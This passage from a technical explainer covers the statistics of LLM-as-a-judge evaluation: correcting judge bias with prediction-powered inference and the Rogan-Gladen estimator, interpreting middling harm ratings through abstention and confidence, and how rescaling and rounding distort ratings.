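$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - r^2\left(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

If $r^2$ is 0.4, 50 labels among 1,000 items are worth about 81 labels, so the judge adds the equivalent of about 31. With a correlation of 0.9 ($r^2$ = 0.81), they are worth about 217. Arawjo recommends an $r^2$ of at least 0.4 and at least 30 labels for each system or group. Using the judge is hardly worthwhile if $r^2$ is below 0.2. The labeled items must be a random sample, and researchers should not use them to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then make fewer errors on them than on the rest.

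Arawjo also gives an example in which six judges scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and their scores were averaged. On 30 essays per topic, the average had a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.66 with human scores, which Landis and Koch would call substantial. Without a correction, a statistical test on the judges' scores found a difference between topics ($p$ = 0.0002), but human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference between topics ($p$ = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and underrated another by 0.06. After the correction, the difference was no longer significant ($p$ = 0.31).

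Higher agreement can make false findings more common. In Arawjo's simulations with biased judges and ordered categories, they were most frequent when weighted kappa or the ICC was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias between groups becomes statistically significant when a judge has little random error. Judges without bias did not produce extra false findings, so high agreement isn't harmful in itself.

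For yes/no verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an older correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of items the judge flags, $q_1$ is its recall and $q_0$ is its specificity, the share of harmless items it doesn't flag. If a judge flags 12% of items with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate of harm is 0.07/0.75 = 9.3%. When harm is rare, a small error in the estimate of specificity can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the judge flags only 3%, the same formula gives −2.7%.

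Chen and colleagues prove that PPI gives more precise averages than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the labeled items are a random sample. Rogan-Gladen can still be useful when the sample isn't random, because a labeled set with an unusually high share of harmful items can give the right recall and specificity as long as its items are otherwise similar to the traffic.

Both corrections should allow for a judge making different errors on different systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system in a comparison, because a small remaining bias can change which of two nearly equal systems scores higher. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates estimated from imperfect human labels measure agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth.

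### What a rating of 50 can mean

A judge might rate a response 50 because it is moderately harmful, because the judge is uncertain whether it is harmless or dangerous, or because people disagree about it. The 50 might also be a default answer for a response the judge couldn't assess. A platform should handle each case differently. More context or a human reviewer could resolve uncertainty, but disagreement calls for a policy decision, and a default answer probably calls for a better prompt.

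A single rating can't distinguish these cases. The table lists what each would probably look like under three checks.

| Reason for the 50 | Repeated runs | With a "cannot assess" option | Several human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate harm | Near 50 | Still gives a rating | Near 50 |
| Uncertainty | Near 50 or widely spread | May abstain | Could be anything |
| Disputed harm | Near 50 or widely spread | May still give a rating | Some low, some high |
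| Default answer | Near 50 | Should abstain | Could be anything |

Repeated runs are informative when their ratings vary a lot. If a judge gives a response 10 on half of its runs and 90 on the other half, the average of 50 matches none of its ratings. But an uncertain judge can also give 50 every time, so stable ratings of 50 don't prove that the harm is moderate. Some variation is normal. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* collected ten ratings of each response, and at least one in five differed from the response's most common rating.

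Letting judges abstain can reveal default answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gave judges deliberately flawed items that combined images and text, and later allowed them to answer "N/A" instead of giving a score. On one group of items, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL then abstained nearly half the time, so many of their earlier scores were for items they would have declined to assess. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically as a judge, rarely abstained, but this doesn't mean it could assess the items.

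A single option for not taking a side may not be enough, because conflicting evidence and insufficient evidence are different reasons to choose it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) treats them as separate verdicts and finds that judges use such verdicts too rarely, even when their instructions allow them. A harm prompt could offer "people would disagree about this" and "I can't tell" as separate answers. Researchers would still need labels from several people to check whether people actually disagree.

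Asking a separate question about confidence seems the most direct way to distinguish moderate harm from uncertainty. A judge could then answer "50, very confident" or "50, not confident". But stated confidence can be badly wrong. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about legal decisions and gave its confidence in each answer. When none of the choices was correct and it could abstain, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Treating answers with confidence below 0.90 as abstentions removed many of these wrong choices, but finding a threshold that works requires labeled data. These numbers may not carry over to harm ratings, but they are a good reason to test stated confidence before relying on it.

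### Rescaling and rounding

The linear map −150 + 4 × rating converts the compressed model's ratings back to all five human labels exactly, because the model gives each label a different rating and makes no random errors.

If the ratings also contain random errors, the same repair would multiply those errors by 4. Suppose $k$ is 0.25, the labels have a standard deviation of 20, and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 5. Errors and real differences in harm then contribute equally to the variation in the ratings. The calibration slope is 2, so the best linear map stretches the ratings by a factor of 2 and leaves them less spread out than the labels.

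Rounding causes a different problem, because it can give the same rating to items with different labels. If the compressed model could answer only in multiples of ten and rounded halves up, its ratings would be 40, 50, 50, 60 and 60. The best map would turn these into 10, 40, 40, 80 and 80, but it could not separate B from C or D from E. Many programming languages instead round halves to the nearest even number, which would give 40, 40, 50, 60 and 60. B would then share a rating with A rather than C.

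Compression on a short scale can erase every difference when ratings are rounded. On a scale from 1 to 5 with a neutral value of 3 and $k$ = 0.2, the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, which all round to 3. The correlation is then undefined, and no map can do better than predicting the average label for every item. This happens whenever $k$ is below 0.25, even if the judge distinguished all five levels perfectly before rounding.

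Rounding can distort human labels too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), each label is the average of two people's ratings of a quality such as grammar, rounded to a whole level. Of the 1,548 averages, 725 fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded all of them up. As a result, 36.3% of the labels were a 4 or a 5, compared with 25.4% of the individual ratings. A judge that gave 4s and 5s as often as the raters did would have appeared to give too few. Keeping the half levels would have prevented this.

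For model ratings, the best protection is the probability-weighted mean, which keeps information that whole-number scores lose. A judge with $k$ = 0.2 that writes a 3 may have a weighted mean of 3.4, which corresponds to a label of 5. When Liu and colleagues combined the outputs of several judges, the average rank correlation with human labels was 0.263 using only the written scores, 0.310 using only the probability-weighted means, and 0.367 using both. But if a judge puts all of its probability on 3 for every item, the weighted mean is always 3, and researchers need a different prompt, scale or judge to tell the items apart.
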